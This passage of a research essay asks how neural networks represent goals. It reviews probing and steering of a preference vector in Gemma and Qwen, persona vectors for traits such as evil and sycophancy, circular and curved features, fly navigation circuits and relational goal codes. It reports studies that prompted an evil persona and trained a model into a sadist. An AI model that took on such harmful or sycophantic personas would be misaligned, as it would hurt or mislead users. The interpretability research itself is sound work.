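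They then gave each task a score μ that best explained the choices. According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post about the project, the formula was

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have equal scores, the model picks each half the time. If A is one unit ahead, the model picks A about 84% of the time, and if it is two units ahead, about 98%. There are nearly 18 million pairs of 6,000 tasks, so an algorithm concentrated on pairs with similar scores, where another choice is most informative. In the post, about 15 comparisons per task were enough for repeat runs to correlate with the original scores at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The model liked mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests.

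Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict a task's score from the model's activations. The model read a single task, with no alternative to compare it to, and the probe used the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks. Each layer of Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 dimensions, enough to fit any 4,000 scores, so only the results on new tasks count as evidence. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they left out a whole topic, such as coding, and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

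The probe may only recognise kinds of task. A probe that could detect harmful requests and mathematics problems would predict many of the model's choices without tracking how much the model liked anything. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on a text encoder, a separate network that converts a text into a vector summarising its content. The preference vector did better than the encoder probe in both models, and its advantage grew on unseen topics. This is some evidence that the preference vector does more than recognise kinds of task, though a task's content clearly predicts much of the model's preference for it.

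The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although its training data was about tasks. The average scores for the two groups were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and about 1.27 in Qwen. This may be because the models represent saying something true as better than saying something false. Or the vector may track something broader than preference, such as approval or agreement. Gilg and colleagues mention a related 2025 result from Yi-Long Lu and colleagues, who found a single axis in a smaller Qwen model that affected its judgments about value, sentiment and truth.

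### Keeping the task fixed and changing the preference

A better way to distinguish evaluation from description is to keep the task the same and change how much the model likes it. When Gilg and colleagues added a line such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. Some tests set two preferences against each other, for example by giving a mathematics problem about cheese to a model prompted to love cheese and find mathematics tedious. The correlation was still 0.88, even though the prompt did not specify which preference should take priority.

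In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues changed only one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. In one version the character is fascinated by talks on AI, and in another the character finds them painfully dull. The researchers compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The score for the task that matched the changed sentence shifted more than any other in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

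In the most striking test, the prompt told the model to play a persona named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive tasks. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote the beginning of a compliant answer to each, and applied the probe to the end of the answer.

| Average score for harmful tasks minus harmless ones, Gemma | Default assistant | Evil persona |
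|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder probe | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Harmless tasks scored higher with the default assistant, while harmful tasks scored higher along the same direction with the evil persona. The encoder probe received the same conversations, including the description of Kross, but still scored harmless tasks higher. A different persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, reduced the gap but did not reverse it, so adding just any persona to the prompt does not cause the reversal.

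The reversal is less general than it appears in the table. Gilg and colleagues tested two models at two places in the conversation, the end of the user's message and the end of the assistant's answer. They found a clean reversal only in Gemma at the end of the answer. In the other three cases, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. Instructions also affect the encoder probe, since its scores for true and false statements reversed when the model was instructed to lie. The cheese and biography experiments are therefore better evidence than the evil persona that the vector tracks evaluation in both models, though the evil persona does show how far the evaluation can move in one of them.

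### Changing the choice

If the model uses this direction when it chooses, adding a vector along it to a task's activations should make the model more likely to pick that task. Gilg and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs of tasks in Gemma. They added the vector to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from the activations on the words of the other. At the strongest setting, the vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation at the layer where they added it.

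Pushing one task down along the direction and the other up made the probability of choosing the first about 0.01, and doing the opposite made it about 0.99. Vectors of the same length in random directions had no effect. The method worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was not. Pushing only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, it was much easier to reduce the model's preference for one of them than to increase it, perhaps because the model already liked most harmless tasks.

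The same vector worked on other personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker. On average, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. When Gilg and colleagues steered the evil persona towards a harmless task and away from a harmful one, it chose the harmless one. This helps to rule out the idea that the vector just makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, since that would be expected to always move the evil persona towards the harmful task. The researchers acknowledge that other explanations remain possible, such as that the vector makes a task more salient.

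Gilg and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's, but steering moved its choices by only about 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did not help. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each word through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer. For now, the evidence that a preference direction affects choices comes mainly from one model.

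Even in Gemma, directions other than this vector carry information about preferences. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well. It did badly on unseen topics, so the original vector does seem special in capturing what the model likes across topics. But removing it while the model was choosing changed only 1 to 2% of choices, whereas removing a random direction changed 4 to 25%. The model can apparently get the same information elsewhere. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that there is a direction that predicts and steers preferences, not that it is the only one.

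### Ratings and standards

The main objection to this evidence is that the preference vector encodes a rating rather than a goal. It tracks how good an option is by the model's current standards, but it does not contain those standards. When the model plays Damien Kross, its standards are very different from the assistant's, yet the same direction still separates the options it prefers from those it doesn't. The vector alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model's goal is to help people or hurt them.

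The commuting agent's standards are the weights w, and its rating of a route is the single number w · ψ. Suppose the agent encodes that number along a direction v in a later layer, so that other parts of the network can use it. A researcher who trains a probe on the ratings will find v. Hunger changes w but not v. Steering along v while the agent considers a route makes that route seem better without making the agent care more about coffee.

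Gilg and colleagues' steering works in the same way. The researcher picks a task, and the push makes the model choose it. To make Gemma prefer harmless tasks in general, the researcher would have to identify the harmless task in every pair and push that one, so the standards would come from the researcher. Pushing along the vector throughout a conversation also does not give the model a particular goal. It raised a judge's ratings of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9 with the evil persona, but with the default assistant the ratings stayed at the bottom of the scale however hard Gilg and colleagues pushed.

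One of three replies is that the objection is about goals, while the claim was about preferences. Preferring the train to the taxi means rating the train higher, so a direction that contains those ratings encodes the preference even if the reasons for it are encoded elsewhere. This reply is fair, and it matches the claim made by Gilg and colleagues, who describe the vector as an evaluative representation.

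A more ambitious reply defines a goal as a utility function. Measuring the model's activations along the vector for enough options gives a list of utilities, and on von Neumann and Morgenstern's account, a goal consists of nothing more. But the goal is then the whole list, and a researcher has to run the model on every option to get it. The vector is the scale on which the model represents the utilities, and two models with opposite goals could use the same scale.

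The best reply is that the standards may be a direction too, and that Gilg and colleagues would have missed it because they trained their probes on ratings. In successor-feature and forward-backward agents, the standards are a vector, w or z. Something similar could happen in a language model when its standards come from the prompt. In the biography experiment, one sentence changes how the model rates a task that appears later. Information from that sentence has to reach the activations where the model rates the task, and it could get there as a vector that works like z. If it does, there should be a vector that, added once without reference to any particular task, raises the ratings of every task of one kind and lowers the ratings of others.

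This reply is weaker for the default assistant, which has no persona prompt. Its dislike of harmful requests comes from training, so it is stored in the network's weights. The weights could produce a low rating for a harmful request without any activation that represents "avoid harm". The preference would then be dispositional, and only the rating of the current task would be encoded as a direction.

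The objection also assumes that the direction stays the same when the standards change, which is only partly true. The assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.243. That is better than the −0.146 from assuming that the persona shares the assistant's preferences, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Across pairs of other personas, a probe's predictions matched the preferences of the persona it was trained on (0.67) better than those of the persona it was applied to (0.43). Gilg and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each persona, and these probes were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09. They argue that probes with quite different weights can still read the same feature, which is plausible given how far reading vectors can tilt to cancel out interference. Training a probe on four personas instead of one,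 with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71, which supports a shared direction.

When the new standards come from further training, the results conflict. Gilg and colleagues took a small Llama model and versions of it that other researchers had trained to have different characters, such as sarcastic or poetic. A probe from the original model predicted the preferences of all 11 characters better than the original model's own preferences did. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe failed to predict the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10), and the sadist's probe failed on the assistant too. Training may have given the sadist a partly separate way of representing preferences.

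### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are better candidates for a direction that encodes standards. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activation on answers that show the trait and its average activation on answers that don't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Researchers also use persona vectors to spot training examples that are likely to change a model's character.

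A persona vector, unlike the preference vector, does not have to be applied to a particular option. Adding the sycophancy vector makes the model more flattering whatever the user asks. This is more like changing the commuter's weights than changing the rating of one route.

Some of the traits also include goals. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil partly as putting the destruction or torment of humans "above all other goals", and sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first. But its other personas include "passionate", which is largely about energetic language, and "loser", which is about low confidence. A model could talk like a villain and still choose the harmless task. A researcher could test whether the evil vector changes preferences by adding it to the default assistant, having the model choose between pairs of tasks, and checking whether harmful tasks now score higher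 along the preference vector. If they did, that would be good evidence for a direction that changes the model's standards.

A vector for evil would not identify a single goal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts a language model's evil answers into four types from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, in response to a threatened ego, for the sake of an ideal, and for pleasure. The mixture changed as the model trained. Sadism, for example, became more common early on, while the direction of the evil vector was also changing. Harm is an instrumental goal for someone who hurts people for money, but a final goal for a sadist. Both would score high on the evil vector, but only the first would stop if there were an easier way to get the money.

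## The view that goals need circles, surfaces or several dimensions

One direction is enough to represent a rating, because ratings run from worse to better. Many goals do not lie on such a scale. Compass headings form a circle, since a hiker who starts with the goal of walking north and keeps adjusting it a little clockwise will go through east, south and west and return to north. Places on a map have two coordinates, as do the target squares in maze-solving networks, and positions in the night sky form a sphere. A network that keeps similar headings close together in activation space needs at least two dimensions to represent them, and it needs at least three to do the same for positions in the sky.

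### Steering a heading

Suppose a network stores the heading it should follow, g, as the pair (cos g, sin g), with angles measured clockwise from north, so that north is (1, 0) and east is (0, 1). As on the three-outcome circle, each heading has its own direction, but no single direction represents the heading as a variable. If the goals are spread evenly over the compass, a linear probe for the heading in degrees can explain at most 61% of the variance, however much data it is trained on, because 1 degree and 359 degrees have almost the same activation. Two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, together recover the heading exactly.

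Steering has a similar problem. Adding a fixed vector shifts every point by the same amount, which changes some goals a lot and others not at all:

| Original goal | After adding (1, 0) | After adding (3, 0) | After rotating by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| north (0°) | 0°, length 2 | 0°, length 4 | 45°, length 1 |
| east (90°) | 45°, length 1.41 | 18°, length 3.16 | 135°, length 1 |
| south (180°) | no heading, length 0 | 0°, length 2 | 225°, length 1 |
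| west (270°) | 315°, length 1.41 | 342°, length 3.16 | 315°, length 1 |

Adding the vector moves the goals towards north and off the circle. A rotation by an angle r replaces (x, y) with (x cos r − y sin r, x sin r + y cos r), which turns every goal by the same amount and keeps it on the circle. Adding a single vector can't do this. For example, adding (−1, −1) turns an easterly goal a quarter turn clockwise, to south, but turns a northerly goal a quarter turn anticlockwise, to west.

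A defender of directions can answer that researchers usually want to give an agent one particular goal, and that adding a vector works for this. Adding (3, 0) brings every goal to within 20 degrees of north, but the new goals are two to four times as far from the centre as the original ones. It would take an experiment on the particular network to find out whether later layers use only the angle, treat the extra length as a stronger goal, or produce nonsense.

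### Irreducible features

Two dimensions alone are no challenge to the linear picture, since any two unrelated one-dimensional features fill a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that separates these cases from real multi-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes, and then split them into two groups, so that at least one of these conditions holds:

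- The two groups are statistically independent, so the values in one give no information about the values in the other. The latitude and longitude of places could be like this.
- The two groups are never active together. A feature for dog breeds, with one axis per breed, would be like this.

A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no choice of axes makes its coordinates independent or leaves at most one of them nonzero at a time. The circle of headings is irreducible. Its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1 under any rotation of the axes, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y, and both coordinates are nonzero for almost every heading.

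Real activations rarely fit such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure how close a feature comes to being reducible. For a two-dimensional feature, the first score is the mutual information between the two axes, taken at the rotation that makes it smallest. The second is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. A circle should score high on the first and low on the second.

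Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that need more than one dimension. A sparse autoencoder uses only a few vectors at a time, so it tends to cover a circle with many vectors that point to different parts of it, even though two would span the plane. The researchers therefore grouped vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group represented. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they found three groups that represented the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on the two scores combined. Mistral 7B, another language model, also had circles for days and months.

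Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions right, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, so a network can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

The main experiment changed the starting day inside the two larger models. Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activations at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to where Thursday belongs, and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the prompts, so the model could not get the original day from elsewhere. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from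 a prompt about Thursday. The plane is therefore enough for the calculation, though the experiment does not show that the model normally relies on the plane alone.

They also tried points inside and outside the circle, from its centre to twice its radius. They concluded from the pattern of Mistral 7B's answers that the angle encodes the day. This is somewhat encouraging for steering a heading by adding a vector, because the model could still give a meaningful answer when the point was off the circle.

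Mistral 7B can place times between the seven days on its circle, so the days are not just separate labels that happen to sit in a ring. When Engels and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the first fell towards Sunday on the circle and the second towards Tuesday.

Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether few exist or their method missed them. They accept that their circles are linear in the broader sense that Olah prefers, because each circle lies in a plane and is added to the model's other features. The circles contradict the narrower claim that every feature has one dimension.

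### Counts, stars and averages

Later work found curves and surfaces in larger models. In the case most relevant to goals, a model has to compare where it is with where it must stop. When a language model continues a text with a fixed line width, it has to predict when the line will break. It cannot see the page and receives only words and word fragments. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model starts a new one.

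When Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Such a curve is a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which a network represents the values of one feature. Although the count isn't stored along a straight line, a linear probe predicts it very well, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, because the curve advances steadily in one direction while it twists in the others.

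Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension would be too few to represent the count well, while 150 separate dimensions would be wasteful. A twisting curve can be much longer than a straight line through the same region, so it can keep neighbouring counts further apart. When they replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count, the model's predictions about where to break the line changed. Removing this part had a large effect only where the correct prediction was a new line.

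The model also has a curve for the line width. It compares the two curves using attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. A head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset, and responds strongly when the number of characters left is in a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. This is the same kind of operation as rotating a heading, and a vector for "more characters" could not replace it.

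Positions in the sky are an example with more dimensions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026), the researchers put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They recorded the activations of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, and fitted a linear map from the activations to points on a sphere. They tested the map on each object after fitting it to all the others. In six of the models, the map accounted for 65 to 85% of the variation in position at best, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions were often off by about one constellation.

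A flat map of the sky would have an edge, where longitude jumps from 360 degrees to 0. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no trace of that jump in the main dimensions of the activations, which supports a sphere. But they did not intervene on the sphere, and the models may not use it much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the exception among the seven models, placed over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly for their coordinates. In the other models, the sphere became much weaker when the prompts were about something like a star's age rather than its neighbours.

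In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) intervened on a feature whose correct value is known exactly. They gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so the model had in effect formed a belief about the mean and standard deviation. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation the same, the activations followed a curve.

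A linear approximation of this curve works only locally. A probe that Sarfati and colleagues trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 got steadily worse on pairs further along the curve. A family of probes, one for each mean, identified the right value 87 to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. The researchers also steered the model along a straight line from the average activation for 300 to the average for 700. By the time its predictions centred on 500, they were far too spread out, so the steering had increased the model's uncertainty as well as moving its estimate. Steering along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

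The same would happen to a heading represented as a point on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from north to east is (0.5, 0.5), which has the right angle but only 71% of the right length. The midpoint between north and south is the centre of the circle, which represents no heading. If length encodes how firmly an agent holds its goal, steering the agent along a straight line from one goal to another would weaken the goal along the way.

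### The goal angle of a fruit fly

These experiments show that networks can represent a quantity as a circle or a curve and compute with it, but not that any network represents its goals this way. Weekdays, character counts, stars and averages are all properties of a text, and representing them does not make them goals. The line width comes closest to a goal, since the model keeps its text within it, but it is a regularity that the model picks up from the text. The most direct evidence for a goal represented on a circle comes from the brains of fruit flies.

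An agent that wants to follow a heading g, and currently faces h, needs a signal for which way to turn. A good one is

sin(g − h) = sin g cos h − cos g sin h.

The signal is positive when the goal is to the agent's right and negative when it is to the left. For an agent facing north, the signal is 1 if the goal is east and −1 if it is west. While the heading h stays fixed, the signal is a weighted sum of the goal's two coordinates. When the heading also varies, computing the signal means multiplying the goal's coordinates by the heading's, much as expected utility multiplies utilities by probabilities, so an agent that represents its goal linearly still needs a nonlinear step to act on it.

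Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, traced how flies do this. They fixed each fly in place on a floating ball and showed it a bright bar that moved as the fly turned, as a distant sun would. Flies often choose a heading, apparently at random, and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths. Two groups of neurons each had a bump of activity whose position corresponded to an angle. Researchers already knew that one group, the EPG cells, tracks the direction the fly is facing. The team thought the other, the FC2 cells, might track the direction it wanted to go.

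These two angles are usually the same, because a fly mostly faces the way it wants to walk. To separate them, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds. They analysed the trials in which the fly then turned back to its old heading, which suggests its goal had not changed. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while on average the FC2 bump stayed where it was.

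The researchers then used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two places about half the structure's width apart. If position encodes the goal, activating the two places should produce headings about 180 degrees apart. The average difference was 166 degrees. The same place produced different headings in different flies, because each fly's internal compass has its own offset from the outside world. The position of the bump therefore specifies a heading only in combination with that fly's compass.

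A third group, the PFL3 cells, receives both signals. Mussells Pires and colleagues modelled the firing rate of each cell as

f(cos(h − h₀) + d cos(g − g₀)),

where h₀ and g₀ are the heading and goal that the cell responds to most, d is the relative strength of the goal signal, and f is a nonlinear function that they measured from the cells. The model accounted for 95% of the variation in the average responses. The cell adds its two inputs and does not multiply them, but a nonlinear function of a sum can do the work of a product. If f were squaring, for example, then

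(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab,

and the last term is a product of heading and goal. Across a set of cells with evenly spaced preferences, the squared terms add up to a constant, and the products add up to a cosine of the angle between heading and goal, shifted by a fixed amount. The shift goes one way for the cells that drive right turns and the other way for those that drive left turns. Subtracting the left total from the right total leaves a multiple of sin(g − h). If f were linear, the two totals would always be equal and the fly would never turn.

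The signal is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so this signal alone could leave a fly stuck going the wrong way. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) reports that flies turn quickly in this position and traces this to the PFL2 cells, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Activating these cells made flies turn faster, often in an unpredictable direction, which is enough to get them unstuck. Westeinde and colleagues inferred each fly's goal from its average heading and only presumed which cells carried the goal signal, so the evidence that the goal itself is an angle comes mainly from the FC2 experiments.

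Even the FC2 cells may not store the fly's goal. The bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term heading seemed to stay the same. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the strengths of the connections to these cells could store the memory. The bump would then be the occurrent form of a goal that the fly holds dispositionally in those connections.

A fly's goal heading also depends on what else it wants. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, let flies walk through a virtual corridor of vinegar smell, which attracts them because it suggests food. The flies followed the corridor's edge by repeatedly leaving the corridor and coming back. While they were outside, their FC2 cells signalled the direction back to the edge. When the researchers removed a corridor that ran at 45 degrees to the wind, the flies kept walking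 for hundreds of millimetres in the direction that used to lead back to it, so they seem to have remembered the direction but not the distance.

That heading is an instrumental goal. A fly walks across the wind to find the smell again, and it needs a different heading when the corridor runs at a different angle, even though the smell attracts it just as much. The circle represents the direction the fly is currently trying to go, but not its reason for going that way.

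### Circles made of one-dimensional features

A circle can also consist of one-dimensional features. Suppose a network has three features for headings, along three axes at right angles, with these strengths:

1 + cos(g), 1 + cos(g − 120°), 1 + cos(g − 240°)

When the goal is north, the strengths are (2, 0.5, 0.5), and when it is south, they are (0, 1.5, 1.5). The strengths always add up to 3, and the activations trace a circle as g moves through all the compass directions. Every feature is one-dimensional, as the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis requires.

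Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) build a general theory on this idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from the linear picture, with at most K of the M features active on any input, and call these features atomic. They assume that each feature's strength can be recovered from the activation, and that every combination of K features occurs, with varied strengths. They prove that this description of the activations is essentially unique. No other exact description can use fewer than K features per input, and any with a dictionary of fewer than M features must use at least 2K on some inputs. If K is 50, for example, a description with a smaller dictionary will sometimes need at least 100 features.

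The theorem assumes that atomic features exist, so it cannot show that they do. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem with testable consequences. A sparse autoencoder whose dictionary has too few entries for all the features should still find the most common ones, provided that it is close to optimal and uses the right number of features per input. Specifically, it finds every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all the features the dictionary has no room for. The common features should then reappear in every larger dictionary. If sparse autoencoders were just cutting up curves and surfaces, we would expect larger dictionaries to cut them more finely and the original pieces to disappear.

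Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They counted a direction as persistent if every larger dictionary had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In the dictionaries of 4,096 directions, 73% were persistent for one model and 69% for the other. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

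They also rebuilt two curved structures using only the strengths of a few features, ignoring the features' directions. The strengths of 12 month features reproduced the curved arrangement of the original vectors for the 366 dates of the year, and the strengths of 8 colour features did the same for 374 colours. The curve therefore came entirely from which features are active together. For example, a date near the end of January can activate both the January and February features.

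This shows that a circle in activation space does not prove the strong hypothesis false, but it is weaker evidence that one-dimensional features are the right description of circles. Peng and colleagues chose the date and colour features by inspecting the data, and they tested only embedding models, not the inner layers of a model that writes text. The 70% is an average over whole dictionaries, and circles may be only a small part of them. Their second theorem also assumes that when a set of features is active, every combination of strengths can occur and none is much more likely than another. Features on a circle violate this assumption because the strength of one restricts the strengths of the others.

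The weekday experiment also counts against the simplest version of the reply, in which each day has its own atomic feature. If a network combines dozens of features at once, Peng and colleagues' assumptions imply that the seven weekday features would span seven dimensions. But in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, intervening on a plane changed the answer almost as much as intervening on the whole layer. That result fits a circle, or a few overlapping features like the three above, better than it fits seven separate features.

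In other cases the two descriptions may be equally good. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that cover the range of character counts, each active over a different part of it. They describe the features and the curve as two views of the same thing. The features reappeared in dictionaries of different sizes, as Peng and colleagues would predict, although some split by line width.

Which description is right matters less for goals. Whether a goal heading consists of three features or twelve, it is a pattern of strengths across all of them, and no single feature's direction is the goal. To turn a northerly goal south in the example above, a researcher has to lower the first strength by 2 and raise each of the others by 1. The FC2 cells seem to work like this, with each part of the population most active for its own range of headings. When Mussells Pires and colleagues activated the cells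 in one part, activity fell in the other parts, especially those furthest away. The researchers suggest that active cells inhibit less active ones so that the fly has only one goal heading at a time. A list of the features would leave out this constraint, which depends on how the cells affect each other.

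## The view that a goal is a set of relations

On a relational view, a goal's relations to other things define which goal it is. These relations could be distances between states, or the roles that people and things play in what the agent wants, such as who protects whom. Similarly, we can specify a place by its travel times from everywhere else instead of by its coordinates. Travel times are often more useful in a city with a wide river and one bridge, because two addresses can be close on the map and an hour apart on foot.

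### Distances from everywhere

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, represent a goal g by the function

s ↦ d(s, g)

which gives, for every state s, the smallest number of steps from s to g. In a corridor of five cells, each goal is a list of five numbers:

| Goal | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 | From cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
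| cell 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| average of the two lists | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cell 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| cell 2 or cell 4, whichever is nearer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Park and colleagues prove that such a list is sufficient, meaning that some rule for choosing actions can use only the current state and the goal's list and still do as well as any rule could. In the corridor, the rule is to step to the neighbouring cell with the smaller number. They also prove that the list leaves out irrelevant detail. For example, two photographs of the same room in different light count as one goal, even though their pixels differ, because the number of steps to the room from any given starting point is the same for both.

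If a network stored its goal as a position along the corridor, averaging cells 2 and 4 would give cell 3. The average of the distance lists for cells 2 and 4 does not match the list for any cell. Its lowest value occurs at three cells, so an agent following it would stop at whichever of them it reached first. The average also does not represent "cell 2 or cell 4", as the last row shows.

A linear probe would still find a direction that gives the goal's position exactly. Subtracting the last number in the list from the first gives −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for goals at cells 1 to 5. But steering along this direction fails. Adding (1, 0, 0, 0, −1) to the list for cell 2 gives (2, 0, 1, 2, 2), which the probe decodes as cell 3, although the only zero is still at cell 2.

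Most environments have too many states to list, so Park and colleagues train two functions. One turns a state into a vector ψ(s) and the other turns a goal into a vector φ(g), trained so that ψ(s) · φ(g) tracks the distance between the state and the goal. The agent receives φ(g) as its goal, so each goal has a single vector, as in the forward-backward agents. However, the distances constrain only the dot product of the two vectors. Doubling one coordinate of every goal vector and halving the same coordinate of every state vector changes where the goal vectors point but leaves every distance the same. The direction of a goal vector is therefore meaningful only relative to the state vectors.

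On 13 simulated navigation and robotics tasks, agents with these vectors succeeded 41% of the time on average, compared with 34% for agents that received the goal state itself. Agents with the vectors never solved two puzzles that relied on camera images, while agents that received the goal image solved them 22% and 65% of the time. Park and colleagues trace the failure to processing the goal separately from the current image. When they made the agents that received the goal image process it separately too, those agents' success also fell to zero. On these puzzles, the agent seems to need to compare the two images from the start, which a goal vector computed in advance does not allow.

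### A test with exact distances

If agents benefit from knowing distances, exact distances should help them more than estimates. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this in simulated mazes, where a computer can find every shortest path. They replaced the learned goal vectors with lists of exact distances from up to 256 landmarks and kept the rest of the agent the same.

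Across five tasks with one learning algorithm, agents reached the goal 48% of the time with exact distances and 51% with learned vectors. When Sakib and colleagues included a second algorithm, six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference. Agents did better with exact distances in two and with learned vectors in one.

They then added noise to the exact distances in a large maze. At one extreme, the noisy distances were still in almost perfect order for nearby goals but tended to be in reverse order for distant ones. Success fell by only 5 to 6 points, which could be chance. They also gave each goal cell a list of random numbers with no information about distance. Agents succeeded 32% of the time with random numbers, 30% with exact distances and 32% with learned vectors. Sakib and colleagues conclude that a goal vector does little for these agents beyond identifying the goal.

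This is strong evidence against the idea that a network must store its goal as distances, at least in these mazes, but it is consistent with the relational definition. An agent given a random code still has to turn left in some places and right in others to reach the goal, and those turns are different for another goal. In the corridor, a network could learn that code A means going right from cell 1 and left from cells 3, 4 and 5. The relations between the goal and the states would then be in the network's weights, and the code would be a label that selects them.

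Such a label could be a direction, and replacing it with another label would retarget the agent. But a researcher who found the label could work out which cell it stood for only by seeing how the rest of the network used it.

There are also reasons not to generalise too far from the test. The agents' main difficulty was with how their current position was encoded, not their goal. Adding the same kind of random code to the position instead of the goal more than doubled success in the large maze. A different encoding of the position raised success from 32% to 84%, and with that encoding the learned goal vectors did 13 points better than the raw goal. Sakib and colleagues also ran their goal tests only on navigation, whereas one of the largest gains Park and colleagues reported, from 35% to 60%, was on moving two cubes with a robot arm. Finally, a random code gives an agent no basis for reaching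 a goal whose code it has never trained with, whereas distances might.

### Who protects whom

Many goals involve relations between people and things. Suppose the active features in an AI assistant include "user", "company" and "protect". The assistant might be trying to protect the user from the company, or the company from the user. In the linear picture, the activation is the sum of the same three vectors in both cases. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. A network therefore needs some way to record which things go together and in which roles, which is known as the binding problem.

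The same problem arises for wanting. Suppose an agent wants a door to open and fears that an alarm will ring. If its activation is just the sum of the vectors for "want", "fear", "door opens" and "alarm rings", then an agent that wants the alarm to ring and fears that the door will open has the same activation. Even if a network had a clear direction for wanting, a researcher who found it active would still need to find out what the network wanted.

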